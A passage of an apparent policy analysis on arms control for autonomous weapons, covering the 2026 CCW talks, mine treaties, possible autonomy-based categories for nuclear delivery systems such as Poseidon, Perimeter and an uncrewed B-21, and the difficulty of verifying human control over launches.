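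A party to the Mine Ban Treaty has four years to destroy its stockpile, and a party to the cluster convention has eight. Destruction makes compliance simpler still, because once the stockpile is gone, nobody needs to check how a particular mine is set. The Claymore is an exception, since an army can keep it and add a tripwire later. Some governments have reported destroying the tripwire parts, but outsiders mostly have to trust them.

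The treaties can depend on that trust because a few hidden mines would not change the balance of power. A government also benefits from complying even if its neighbours don't, because its own mines no longer kill its own farmers. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither ban, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They did so because they feared a Russian attack and no longer wanted to give up a weapon that Russia could use, not because the treaty's definition had failed.

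### Looking for a definition of autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that these weapons are defined by what they do, not what they look like, and that they need not use AI. The person who activates one may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

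In September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts agreed on a description, which they call a "characterization", perhaps because it commits governments to less than a definition would. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, gives and examines the wording. Two earlier versions appear in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, and in the experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*. The table shows what changed.

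| | Draft discussed in 2025 | Draft of December 2025 | Agreed text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts are linked | "integrated combination" | "functionally integrated combination" | "combination" of parts "operating together" |
| What the system does | selects and engages | identifies, selects and engages | identifies, selects and engages |
| Who does not intervene | a human user | a human operator | a human being operating the system |
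| Test of ability | "can" | "can" | "is capable of" |

One of the longest arguments was over the word "identify". Adding it narrows the description, because a system may then fall outside if a person identifies the target and the machine does the rest. Land mines might also be excluded on a strict reading, since a mine engages whoever steps on it but its pressure plate hardly identifies anyone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has nevertheless called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons.

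Sari is more concerned about the phrase "operating together". Under the earlier wording, a part belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A missile battery can use a weather station's data but can fire without it, so the station would not have counted. The chair of the talks said that the new wording means the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow, so nobody can list the system's parts in advance. Since the test is what a system can do, even a sensor that has never helped in an attack might count. Inspectors would therefore have no fixed set of parts to check, whereas a mine's fuse is a single object they can examine.

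The experts also had to decide how much human planning would stop a weapon from counting as autonomous. Under the December draft, a weapon is still autonomous even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. In a United Nations transcript of a later session, a speaker, apparently the chair, explained that this includes setting a whole class of targets, within which the system itself decides what to attack. For example, if an operator tells a drone to destroy tanks and the drone finds a tank, the drone has selected the target.

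Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. It objects that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the rest. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons. Amended Protocol II, to which both the United States and Russia are parties, expresses reliability as a percentage. Setting a failure rate is much easier for a timer than for software that recognizes targets, but without some such standard, a future treaty would leave each government to judge its own weapons.

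### The conference of November 2026

On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for treaty negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

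Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year, after 25 days of negotiation in 2027. Like the protocol on mines, it would bind the countries that joined it. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, instead proposed two years, with 15 days of talks in each.

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. Under the draft at about two in the morning on 21 November, governments were to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer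 mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold publishes with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the parties settled on "elaborate" and made no commitment to binding rules.

The experts have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the work would clarify which weapons governments can prohibit under the existing laws of war and which they can only regulate. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. According to Anews, it wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly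 target people, and to restrict the rest. Singling out weapons that target people resembles the Mine Ban Treaty's distinction between antipersonnel and anti-vehicle mines.

Washington and Moscow both prefer voluntary guidelines. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, cites diplomats who said that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks in Geneva, while the American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. The Americans also said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons when they met in Shenzhen that week.

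The same article lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. (It is inconsistent about Britain, France and Germany, placing European governments among the supporters but naming these three among the opponents of binding rules.) A protocol may restrict China little, depending on how it defines the weapons. In a paper for the talks in 2018, China said that a lethal autonomous weapon should have five characteristics: it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be terminated once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any weapon would meet all five, so a treaty based on them would ban almost nothing. Strategic arms treaties never used the third characteristic, the absence of recall, as a category.

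### Nuclear weapons are outside the talks

Article 8 of the CCW allows new protocols on "other categories of conventional weapons", so a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons could not regulate nuclear ones. The experts' draft of December 2025 makes this limit explicit with the phrase "within the scope of the application of the CCW", but the phrase is in square brackets, which mark words that governments have not accepted. The cluster convention likewise covers only a "conventional munition".

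The description agreed in September does not mention the type of warhead. By itself, it would cover a nuclear torpedo that searched for an aircraft carrier, but the convention would exclude that torpedo. The results could be odd for bombers that carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. If a B-21 flew without a crew and chose its own targets, a protocol could cover it when it carried conventional bombs but not when it carried nuclear ones, even though its software would be the same.

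Governments could avoid the limit by negotiating elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has suggested the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. A treaty negotiated there could include nuclear weapons. But the nuclear powers would be very unlikely to join it, and including their missiles would give them another reason to oppose the whole project.

### What carries over to nuclear delivery

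The Hague rule that torpedoes must become harmless if they miss their mark comes close to a rule on autonomy for a nuclear delivery vehicle. It does not mention the type of explosive, so it could cover Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo. If the rule is customary law, it would bind Russia even though Russia never joined the convention, and a Poseidon that lost its way would have to become harmless. Russia could argue that the drafters had in mind weapons that ran for a few kilometres. The rule also does not cover the worst case, in which a torpedo reaches its target harbour a week after a ceasefire, because that torpedo has not missed its mark.

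A time limit would deal with that case. The Hague convention's one-hour rule and the protocol's 120-day limit don't depend on how sophisticated the weapon is, so the same approach could work for a torpedo with simple navigation. Designers could fit its fuze with a battery that runs out after a set number of days, as they do for mines. Russia might see some benefit too, because another navy could recover a live warhead from the seabed.

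The experts' description of autonomous weapons would suit nuclear weapons less well, because it depends on who selects the target. Planners selected Perimeter's targets years in advance, and in automatic mode a machine might determine when to fire. So even if the description applied to nuclear weapons, it would probably exclude Perimeter and every ballistic missile, though it would cover a Poseidon built to hunt ships. The cluster convention's preference for weapons that find a single target makes even less sense here, since a nuclear explosion affects a wide area however precisely the weapon selects its aim point.

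Mine treaties also depend on conditions that nuclear powers would not accept for their own arsenals. Parties to these treaties describe their fuses in public and destroy the banned weapons. A nuclear power that accepted a rule on autonomy would keep its missiles and want to hide how they work. Cheating on such a rule could also do more harm. An army that secretly kept a crate of tripwires for its Claymores might hurt some people, but the treaty would survive. If a government secretly kept an automatic mode for its missiles, a faulty sensor could start a nuclear war, and the other parties might not learn of the violation until the missiles arrived.

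## Possible autonomy-based categories, tested on real nuclear systems

A government that wanted a nuclear arms treaty to take account of autonomy would have to define it about as exactly as earlier treaties defined range or launch weight. Five definitions would cover most of the concerns that Poseidon, Perimeter and the B-21 have raised:

- Crew: the vehicle carries a nuclear weapon and has nobody aboard.
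- Recall: after launch, nobody can order the vehicle to turn back, change course or disarm itself.
- Time: more than six hours can pass between the last moment when a person could stop the weapon and its detonation.
- Target: after launch, the weapon can select a target, or replace the one its owner set, without a person choosing the new one.
- Launch order: equipment can launch a nuclear weapon without a person deciding on that launch.

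A treaty could then cap or ban whatever met a definition.

### Who has proposed them

The crew criterion comes largely from one Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS (2024) recommends that governments agree not to deploy nuclear weapons on uncrewed systems, and that they create ways to signal that an operator has lost control of such a system. Depp and Scharre, both at CNAS when they wrote their article, would limit the rule to vehicles meant to return.

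Versions of the launch-order criterion are more common. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls on the major nuclear powers to commit formally, ideally in a binding agreement, to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2023 would have banned spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems. Depp and Scharre found a precedent for the bill in the 1980s, when Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for Ronald Reagan's proposed missile defences.

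Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes a similar red line between China and the United States. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, he also wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

The target criterion is adapted from the debate on conventional autonomous weapons, which focuses on selecting and attacking targets. Su and colleagues propose an international ban on "autonomous nuclear weapon systems". The ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, so that governments could not evade it by calling a system conventional. They also write that no autonomous nuclear system is thought to be in operation yet. They must therefore mean something close to the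 target criterion, because every ICBM would already qualify if the test were whether a weapon has no crew or cannot be recalled.

No published proposal for a nuclear treaty seems to use recall or time as a category. This section builds both definitions from the cases of the ICBM, the bomber and Poseidon. The nearest precedent is a list in a 2024 report by the UN secretary-general on conventional autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues summarize. Under that list, human operators should be able to limit how long a weapon operates, change its mission, and interrupt or deactivate it. The Hague rule on drifting mines also set a time limit, but it was one hour.

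### The test

In the table, "yes" means that the definition covers the system. The row for Perimeter assumes its automatic mode.

| System | Crew: nobody aboard | Recall: none after launch | Time: over six hours | Target: weapon can choose or change it | Launch order: not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo-based ICBM | yes | yes | no (about 30 minutes) | no | no |
| Submarine-launched missile | yes | yes | no (about 15 minutes) | no | no |
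| Bomber with crew | no | no | no | no | no |
| Same bomber without crew | yes | depends on radio link and programming | depends on radio link and programming | depends on software | depends on what "launch" means |
| Nuclear cruise missile | yes | yes | usually no (about 3 hours) | no | no |
| Poseidon | yes | probably yes | yes, if no recall | not shown | no |
| Burevestnik | yes | unknown | yes, if no recall | not shown | presumably no |
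| Arsenal under Perimeter | yes, for its missiles | yes, for its missiles | no | no | yes |

The crew and recall criteria each cover every ballistic missile. Under New START, the United States planned a deployed force of 400 ICBMs, 240 submarine-launched missiles and 60 bombers, so either criterion would cover 640 of the 700 vehicles. Banning the vehicles covered would abolish most of the American deterrent, while capping them would add little to New START's overall limit of 700.

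The recall criterion covers these missiles because governments chose not to make them recallable, although recall can be possible. Newer conventional Tomahawk cruise missiles, for example, can receive a new target by satellite during flight. A treaty drafter might therefore count a recallable vehicle as less than one, much as New START counted bombers leniently. But this would reward a government for claiming to have installed a radio link it might never use.

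Depp and Scharre solve the ICBM problem by covering only vehicles that return. Their version then covers just one row of the table, the uncrewed bomber. It probably does not cover Poseidon, although they present it as an example of what they fear. Russia could in principle send Poseidon on patrol, as they argue, but a torpedo that waits at sea and then attacks is still a one-way weapon, and Russia has not shown that it could bring an armed one home.

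A drafter could instead cover every uncrewed vehicle except ballistic missiles. This would include Poseidon and Burevestnik, but also ordinary nuclear cruise missiles, which both countries have had for decades and are still modernizing.

### Where to set the time limit

The time criterion separates Poseidon and Burevestnik from most older weapons only if the threshold is set correctly. The American air-launched nuclear cruise missile flies about 2,400 kilometres at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, so its flight takes nearly three hours and the Hague limit of one hour would include it.

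With a twelve-hour threshold, the treaty would not cover some uses of Burevestnik. The missile flew for 15 hours in its 2025 test, but it spent much of that time flying loops. The direct route to Washington from the probable deployment site north of Moscow is about 7,700 kilometres, which would take roughly eight hours at the test's average speed.

Six hours falls between the two, but only narrowly. Some reports give Russia's Kh-102, a nuclear cruise missile that bombers carry, a range of 4,500 kilometres. At 700 kilometres an hour, it would fly for almost six and a half hours, and Russia would object to a category that included it. The parties would also have to agree whether to measure the planned journey or the longest one possible. The longest is the safer choice, because a submarine can release Poseidon close to a harbour on one voyage and far away on the next. SALT II similarly judged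 missiles by the most their type had done in tests.

If Russia gave Poseidon a receiver that worked throughout the journey, the torpedo would no longer fall in the category, because Russia could stop it until shortly before the explosion. A treaty drafter should want this result if the danger lies in the long period when the torpedo cannot be stopped. The rule would also give Russia a reason to claim that Poseidon had a working receiver when it did not.

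### A bomber that has not yet decided anything

The cells for the uncrewed bomber are marked "depends" because its builders could design it in several ways. One version might turn home whenever it lost its radio link. Another might continue to its target, and if the link failed an hour into a 37-hour mission, nobody could intervene for the remaining 36 hours. The two versions could look identical, and a software change could convert one into the other.

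The launch-order cell needs a precise definition of "launch" because, as Depp and Scharre point out, a person who sends a drone on patrol has not yet decided on a strike. If "launch" means take-off, an uncrewed bomber that chose by itself when to drop its bombs would comply with the treaty as long as an officer had ordered it into the air. The definition would have to cover releasing a weapon from an aircraft as well as firing one from the ground.

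Every answer is no for the crewed bomber because the crew can turn back until they release their weapons. A bomb lands about a minute after release. If they release a cruise missile instead, the cruise missile row applies from then on.

### An almost empty column

No deployed system clearly meets the target criterion. On a missile with several warheads, a computer steers each re-entry vehicle to its own aim point, but planners choose the aim points beforehand. Some cruise missiles compare the ground with a stored map, but they do this to determine their position, not to find targets. Poseidon would meet the criterion if Russia built it to hunt aircraft carriers, and an uncrewed bomber would if its software could pick targets.

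A ban on an empty category could still be useful, since no state would have to destroy anything to comply. Su and colleagues make this argument for acting now, before the technology outpaces diplomacy. But as far as anyone outside Russia knows, such a ban would not cover Poseidon or Perimeter, even if a government signed it because of the dangers they pose.

### What counts as an order

The first four criteria treat an arsenal under Perimeter as ordinary missiles. Only the launch-order criterion could capture the difference, depending on its wording. Russia could say that its leaders give a human order when they activate the system with the preliminary command. To rule out this argument, the treaty would have to require a person to decide on the launch itself, after the event that prompts it.

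A stricter wording could cover too much. If the treaty required the officers responsible for each missile to launch it themselves, it would cover Perimeter's radio signal to the silos. But it would also cover the American system that lets crews on aircraft launch Minuteman missiles by radio if the bunkers on the ground are out of action, even though people still make the decision in that case.

Perimeter with its bunker crew would satisfy the criterion, although the officers might only react to indicator lights. The criterion can require a person at the last step, but it cannot ensure that the person exercises judgement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American statement at the UN talks on conventional weapons that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a system's recommendations exercises little, if any,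 judgement.

### Regulating functions instead of classes

Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, thinks that looking for a class of autonomous weapons was a mistake from the start. He writes about conventional weapons but contrasts them directly with the weapons covered by nuclear treaties. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) argues that negotiators could define and count missiles because a missile is a distinct object. However, armed forces can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon, and nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on people. In a modern network, it can also be unclear where an autonomous weapon begins and ends.

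Sauer proposes that governments regulate the relationship between people and machines by accepting a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. To show where control matters, he divides an attack into steps: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it, engaging it and assessing the result. A drone that flies between waypoints by satellite navigation performs part of the first step, which worries few people. The Israeli Harpy performs every step up to and including engagement. It circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar.

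This approach also makes it harder to escape a rule by relabelling a weapon. Early in the UN talks, some governments tried to classify defensive guns such as the Phalanx as "automatic" to keep them out of a debate about "autonomous" weapons. A functional rule would depend on whether a person selected the target and decided to fire, whatever governments called the gun.

Perimeter supports Sauer's argument, because the missiles are the same whether the system is automatic or not. The B-21 supports it too, if a software update can remove the need for a pilot. Poseidon does not, because special submarines carry it and it resembles nothing else in any navy, so a treaty could name it and cap its launch tubes.

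The functions also need changing before they suit nuclear weapons. Firlej and Taeihagh divide a weapon's functions into trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility, and point out that a machine can control some of these while people control the rest. In a precision-guided munition, the trigger, the mobility and sometimes the navigation are autonomous, but the targeting is not. In the Samsung SGR-1, a South Korean sentry gun, motion detectors find the targets but a person has to fire.

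This scheme classifies a Minuteman III and a Poseidon aimed at a harbour the same way. Both move and steer themselves and detonate their own warheads, while people choose their targets. The four functions don't cover the order to launch, which is the main concern with Perimeter, or the length of the journey, which is the main concern with Poseidon.

The UN list of what operators should be able to do has the opposite problem. Nobody can interrupt an ICBM or change its mission, so a government that applied the list to nuclear weapons would have to give up its ballistic missiles. Even for conventional weapons, American officials prefer the term "judgment" to "control", partly because constant control from launch to impact is nearly impossible.

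A functional rule that the Pentagon wrote for its own conventional weapons in 2012 may be more workable. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its operators intended should either stop or request new instructions from a person. A torpedo deep underwater might not be able to request instructions, but designers could make it stop. The rule would then cover a Poseidon that had gone off course, and no one would have to decide whether Poseidon is "autonomous".

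The argument for defining classes of autonomy is that a treaty could then restrict weapons before they are used. BAKS (2018), a working paper from Germany's federal academy for security policy, notes that rules on developing weapons, as opposed to using them, need a clearly defined object, and doubts that "autonomous weapon systems" provides one. Governments can tolerate this difficulty for conventional weapons, because investigators can examine a bad attack afterwards and hold somebody responsible, but a rule that applies only when a nuclear weapon is used comes too late.

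This suggests using a functional rule for the launch order, where no distinct object exists, and a separate class for vehicles that operate for a long time after they can no longer be recalled. A class works for these vehicles because their builders cannot easily disguise something like a nuclear-powered torpedo as another kind of weapon.

Su and colleagues describe another possibility, in case governments refuse to ban any capability. It is modelled on two Soviet-American agreements on military behaviour. The 1972 agreement set rules for warships and aircraft to avoid dangerous encounters at sea, and the 1989 agreement covered dangerous military activities more generally. A similar agreement could keep uncrewed nuclear-capable aircraft or submarines out of certain areas without limiting their number. Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, also doubts that one measure could be enough,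 and recommends a mixture of unilateral steps, talks, confidence-building measures and formal agreements.

### Limiting qualities as well as numbers

Sauer calls for "a qualitative rather than quantitative approach", which means limiting what weapons can do, not how many there are. He wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* with Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund who studies preventive arms control. Preventive arms control means assessing a military technology before armed forces deploy it and limiting it while that is still easy.

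Strategic arms treaties already have qualitative limits. SALT II banned nuclear missile launchers on the seabed and systems for putting nuclear weapons into orbit. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993 but never brought into force, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. A ban is easier to monitor than a cap in one respect, because a single sighting proves a violation.

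A treaty can also limit a feature by capping the number of weapons that have it. SALT II capped missiles with MIRVs within its larger total, so each side could keep some of them and still plan against a known maximum. A treaty could similarly cap the number of vehicles that spend more than six hours beyond recall.

Without such a sub-limit, Poseidon would hardly affect the totals. The two submarines known to carry it have ten tubes between them, and ten vehicles are less than 1.5 percent of the 700 that New START allowed. Concern about Poseidon does not come from this small increase in the size of the Russian force. Maitre (2022), in *Arms Control and Delivery Vehicles*, makes a related point about proposals to cap warheads alone: delivery vehicles are a separate source of instability and arms racing.

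Numbers are easier to bargain over than definitions, because negotiators can settle on a figure between 20 and 40 torpedoes but cannot split a definition that way. Negotiators may also fear giving up an option before they know its value. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists this wish for flexibility, along with the speed of technical change, among the obstacles to agreements on new technology.

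It argues that people exaggerate the second obstacle. Armed forces adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it, so a definition that governments agreed on now could remain useful for years. That seems right for nuclear forces, which keep equipment for decades. The words "AI" and "machine learning" could still become outdated quickly, but none of the five definitions needs them.

### Whether range and payload are enough

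Many nuclear specialists doubt that AI belongs in arms control. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says that when AI came up, they asked why nuclear policy had to deal with it too. They had more practical problems, such as how many more weapons the United States needed.

A sceptic could add that Poseidon and Burevestnik fell outside New START because they are neither ballistic missiles nor bombers, not because they steer themselves. A new treaty could cover any vehicle that carries a nuclear weapon more than 5,500 kilometres by air, by water or through space. That would include both weapons without requiring negotiators to agree on what autonomy means. The damage to a city also depends on the warhead, regardless of how it was guided.

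For those two weapons, the sceptics are mostly right. Once everyone accepts that a weapon cannot be recalled, even the time criterion only requires measuring distance and speed. But counting by range alone would treat Poseidon as equivalent to an ICBM, and would not address the risk of the torpedo arriving a week after a ceasefire.

Limits on range and payload would not address Perimeter, because automatic launch does not make a missile fly farther or carry more. A treaty that halved the number of missiles would leave the same system controlling the rest. Sceptics could answer that automatic launch is a matter for crisis management, not a weapons treaty. Governments have treated it that way since 1971, with promises that nobody can check.

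Some governments without nuclear weapons object for a different reason. According to Su and colleagues, officials from these governments have said in private meetings that requiring human control might seem to legitimize a human decision to use nuclear weapons. A treaty could state explicitly that it does not legitimize such a decision. The objection still has some force, because a nuclear power could present its compliance as responsible behaviour while expanding its arsenal.

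### Who would give up what

A ban sets the same limit of zero for everyone, but one side may have to give up much more than another. Under the time criterion, Russia would give up Poseidon and Burevestnik, and the United States would give up nothing that it has or is known to be building. In January 2025, Donald Trump announced a large expansion of American missile defences, the "Golden Dome", which gives Moscow a stronger reason to keep weapons designed to get past them. Russia would probably want limits on interceptors in return for giving those weapons up.

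The crew criterion, at least in its narrower form, would restrict the United States more. The country would lose the option of flying a nuclear-armed B-21 without a crew or putting nuclear weapons on the large uncrewed submarines it is developing. Russia would lose the same option for its future aircraft. U.S. leaders might find this easy to accept, given how reluctant American officers have been to put nuclear weapons on drones.

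These two concessions could be the basis of a bargain, since each side would give up something that worries the other. SALT I worked in a similar way. But the United States would be giving up a possibility, whereas Russia would be scrapping weapons it has tested and a submarine it has just built.

The launch-order criterion would also constrain Russia more than the United States. ChinaTalk introduces its conversation by claiming that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does. The claim is plausible, because the United States keeps a large part of its force on submarines that would probably survive a surprise attack, while Russia depends more on land-based missiles. In December 2024, the commander of Russia's missile forces said that replacing people in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which leaves open the possibility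 of doing so later.

Countries with little warning would lose the most. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near the centres that command Pakistan's nuclear forces. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too short for serious discussion, so Pakistan has a strong incentive to automate at least the assessment. Automating the decision as well would be most tempting when warning is this short, and probably most dangerous.

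A ban based on recall, or on the broad version of the crew criterion, would eliminate the ballistic missiles of China and every other country that has them. China would probably give up little under the other three criteria, or under the narrower crew rule for vehicles that come back. Perry World House doubts that the superpower model of arms control can work for three nuclear peers, and sees more promise in agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. A ban on automatic launch would spare China, Russia and the United States the difficult argument over how many missiles China should have compared with the other two, but Russia would still have the most to lose.

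## Whether a treaty could verify how much a weapon decides for itself

If Russia and the United States agreed that a person must decide on every nuclear launch, American inspectors who visited a Russian command post to check would see officers, consoles and keys. They would see the same things if the post could also launch without the officers, because the difference lies in the software and the crew's procedure. If a switch selects the mode, technicians could change it before the inspectors arrived and change it back after they left. Russia could try to prove its good faith by opening the software and the procedure to inspection, but that would show a rival how its launch orders travel and how to block them.

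Even supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons accept much of this. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for a group of scientists who campaign for such a ban, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) write that making a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. They call it "virtually impossible" to verify that a program contains no autonomous option. Inspectors would also need a way to decide objectively whether a weapon is fully autonomous, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that no accepted standard or benchmark exists for this.

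### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though arms races are expensive for both sides, because inspectors would also see other things that could help their own government win a war. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere.

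In a model of arms control, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. There must be enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information against the other state than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

If we ignore the cost of arming, the monitored state has no reason to cheat when

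[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it in that period. S is the value of the agreement, which a cheater loses on discovery, and G is what the cheater gains by succeeding. Suppose G is three times S. For a weapon that takes a long time to build, with λ at 2 percent, a τ of about 4 percent is enough to deter cheating. For a change that can be made quickly, with λ at 20 percent, τ must be 50 percent. These illustrative numbers show why quick changes need much closer monitoring.

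The formula also assumes that a successful cheater will reveal the new weapon to gain bargaining power. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so a state that broke a rule on launch might never reveal the violation.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst when the item a treaty limits is small, quick to produce or similar to something permitted, and when it is close to other secrets, so they expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. Launch software has all four of these properties.

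Iraq in the 1990s shows how weapons inspections can also threaten a government's security. Iraq's Special Security Office both hid the country's weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein, so UN inspectors had to search his palaces and question the people who protected him to confirm that the programmes had ended. At the same time, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

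In launch control, it is even harder to separate the information an inspector needs from the information that would help an attacker. To learn whether people still give the order, an inspector has to find out who they are, where they sit and how they communicate, which is also what an attacker would need to know to prevent retaliation. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state was complying, but Iraq's experience gives governments a reason to distrust such a body.

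A government might also refuse inspection to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A government with an old or unreliable launch system could have the same worry, even if people controlled every step.

The trade-off between inspection and secrecy can ease, as it did in the INF talks. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides later agreed on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that distinguished the banned SS-20 from the similar-looking SS-25 by its neutron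 radiation. A launch computer has no comparable signature, since it looks the same whether a person or the computer makes the decision.

### Cockpits, receivers and keys

Inspectors could look for the equipment that people need to control a weapon. Gubrud and Altmann think a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, because most such vehicles have no room for a person. But an aircraft with a cockpit, such as the B-21, may still be able to fly without a pilot.

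A radio or sonar receiver has the same limitation. Even if Poseidon has one, its software might not act on a recall signal. Russia could demonstrate a recall in a test and then load different software into the torpedoes it deploys.

To verify launch control, inspectors would most obviously look for a pair of key switches too far apart for one person to turn together, which American missile crews have long used. The switches would confirm that two people can launch the missile, but inspectors would have to trace every wire and radio input leading to it to confirm that nothing else can. They would also find legitimate backups, such as the American system for launching Minuteman missiles from aircraft.

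A more convincing design would leave a gap in the launch circuit that a person had to close by hand with a removable part. A missile without the part could not launch, whatever its computer did. Inspectors could check for the gap, although they would still have to look for a hidden wire around it. Inserting the part would slow retaliation, so a government that already fears losing its missiles on the ground would probably reject the design.

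### Sealed records of human commands

Gubrud and Altmann doubted that anyone could prove a weapon had no autonomous mode, so they proposed proving, after an attack, that a person had ordered it. When an operator selected a target and fired, the control console would save what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state would keep this record.

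A device would then compute a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. The device is called a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open to everyone. It would store the hash with the time of the command and send the hash to another glass box on the weapon, which would record when the weapon fired. Inspectors from an international body would collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the operation. If another country later claimed that the weapon had acted by itself, the state could produce the record. The inspectors would check that the record matched the hash and that the command came before the shot.

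The hash proves that nobody changed the record after the box sealed it, but the record may have been false from the start. A computer could issue the command and attach an old video of somebody's hands. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Even a real operator may only have approved what the computer proposed.

The glass box system was designed for remotely controlled weapons that might fire often, and its designers thought that weapons of strategic concern could need stronger measures. After a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to audit the records. Governments could use glass boxes for missile tests and crew drills in peacetime, but the records would only confirm that crews normally launch missiles on command. They would not reveal an automatic mode, which would leave no record until it launched something.

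### Tests, exhibitions and exercises

Test data could reveal more about a vehicle in flight. After testing an uncrewed bomber, a country could hand over telemetry showing every command from the ground and what the aircraft did next, much as START I required for missile tests. If the bomber found and attacked a practice target during an hour without commands, the data would prove that it could act alone. If commands arrived every few seconds, the data would prove that people had controlled that flight, but not that the bomber needed them to.

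A treaty could therefore borrow the type rule from SALT II. Once one aircraft of a type had attacked a target without commands, all aircraft of that type would count as autonomous. A country could evade this rule by developing the software in simulators and flying only supervised tests, but it would then have to trust a nuclear weapon to an autonomous mode it had never tested in flight. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need so much testing under autonomous control that a country would struggle to hide it. Their argument is convincing for a bomber, or for a torpedo that hunts aircraft carriers, but less so for an automatic launch system, which engineers can test in a closed room.

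A government could also exhibit its launch procedure, much as New START required governments to exhibit converted launchers and bombers. Foreign officers would watch a practice order arrive and see the crew check its codes and turn the keys. They could also ask for a harder test, in which the hosts cut the command post's links, fed its sensors the signals of a nuclear explosion and told the crew to do nothing. If the post then transmitted a launch order, the observers would have caught a violation, but if it didn't, they would know only that it was in manual mode that day.

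Observers would also learn what the sensors respond to and how many minutes an order takes to reach the missiles, which would help anyone planning a surprise attack. The hosts could protect themselves by slowing the exercise or using false signals, but then it would no longer show how the real system works.

### Declarations and interviews

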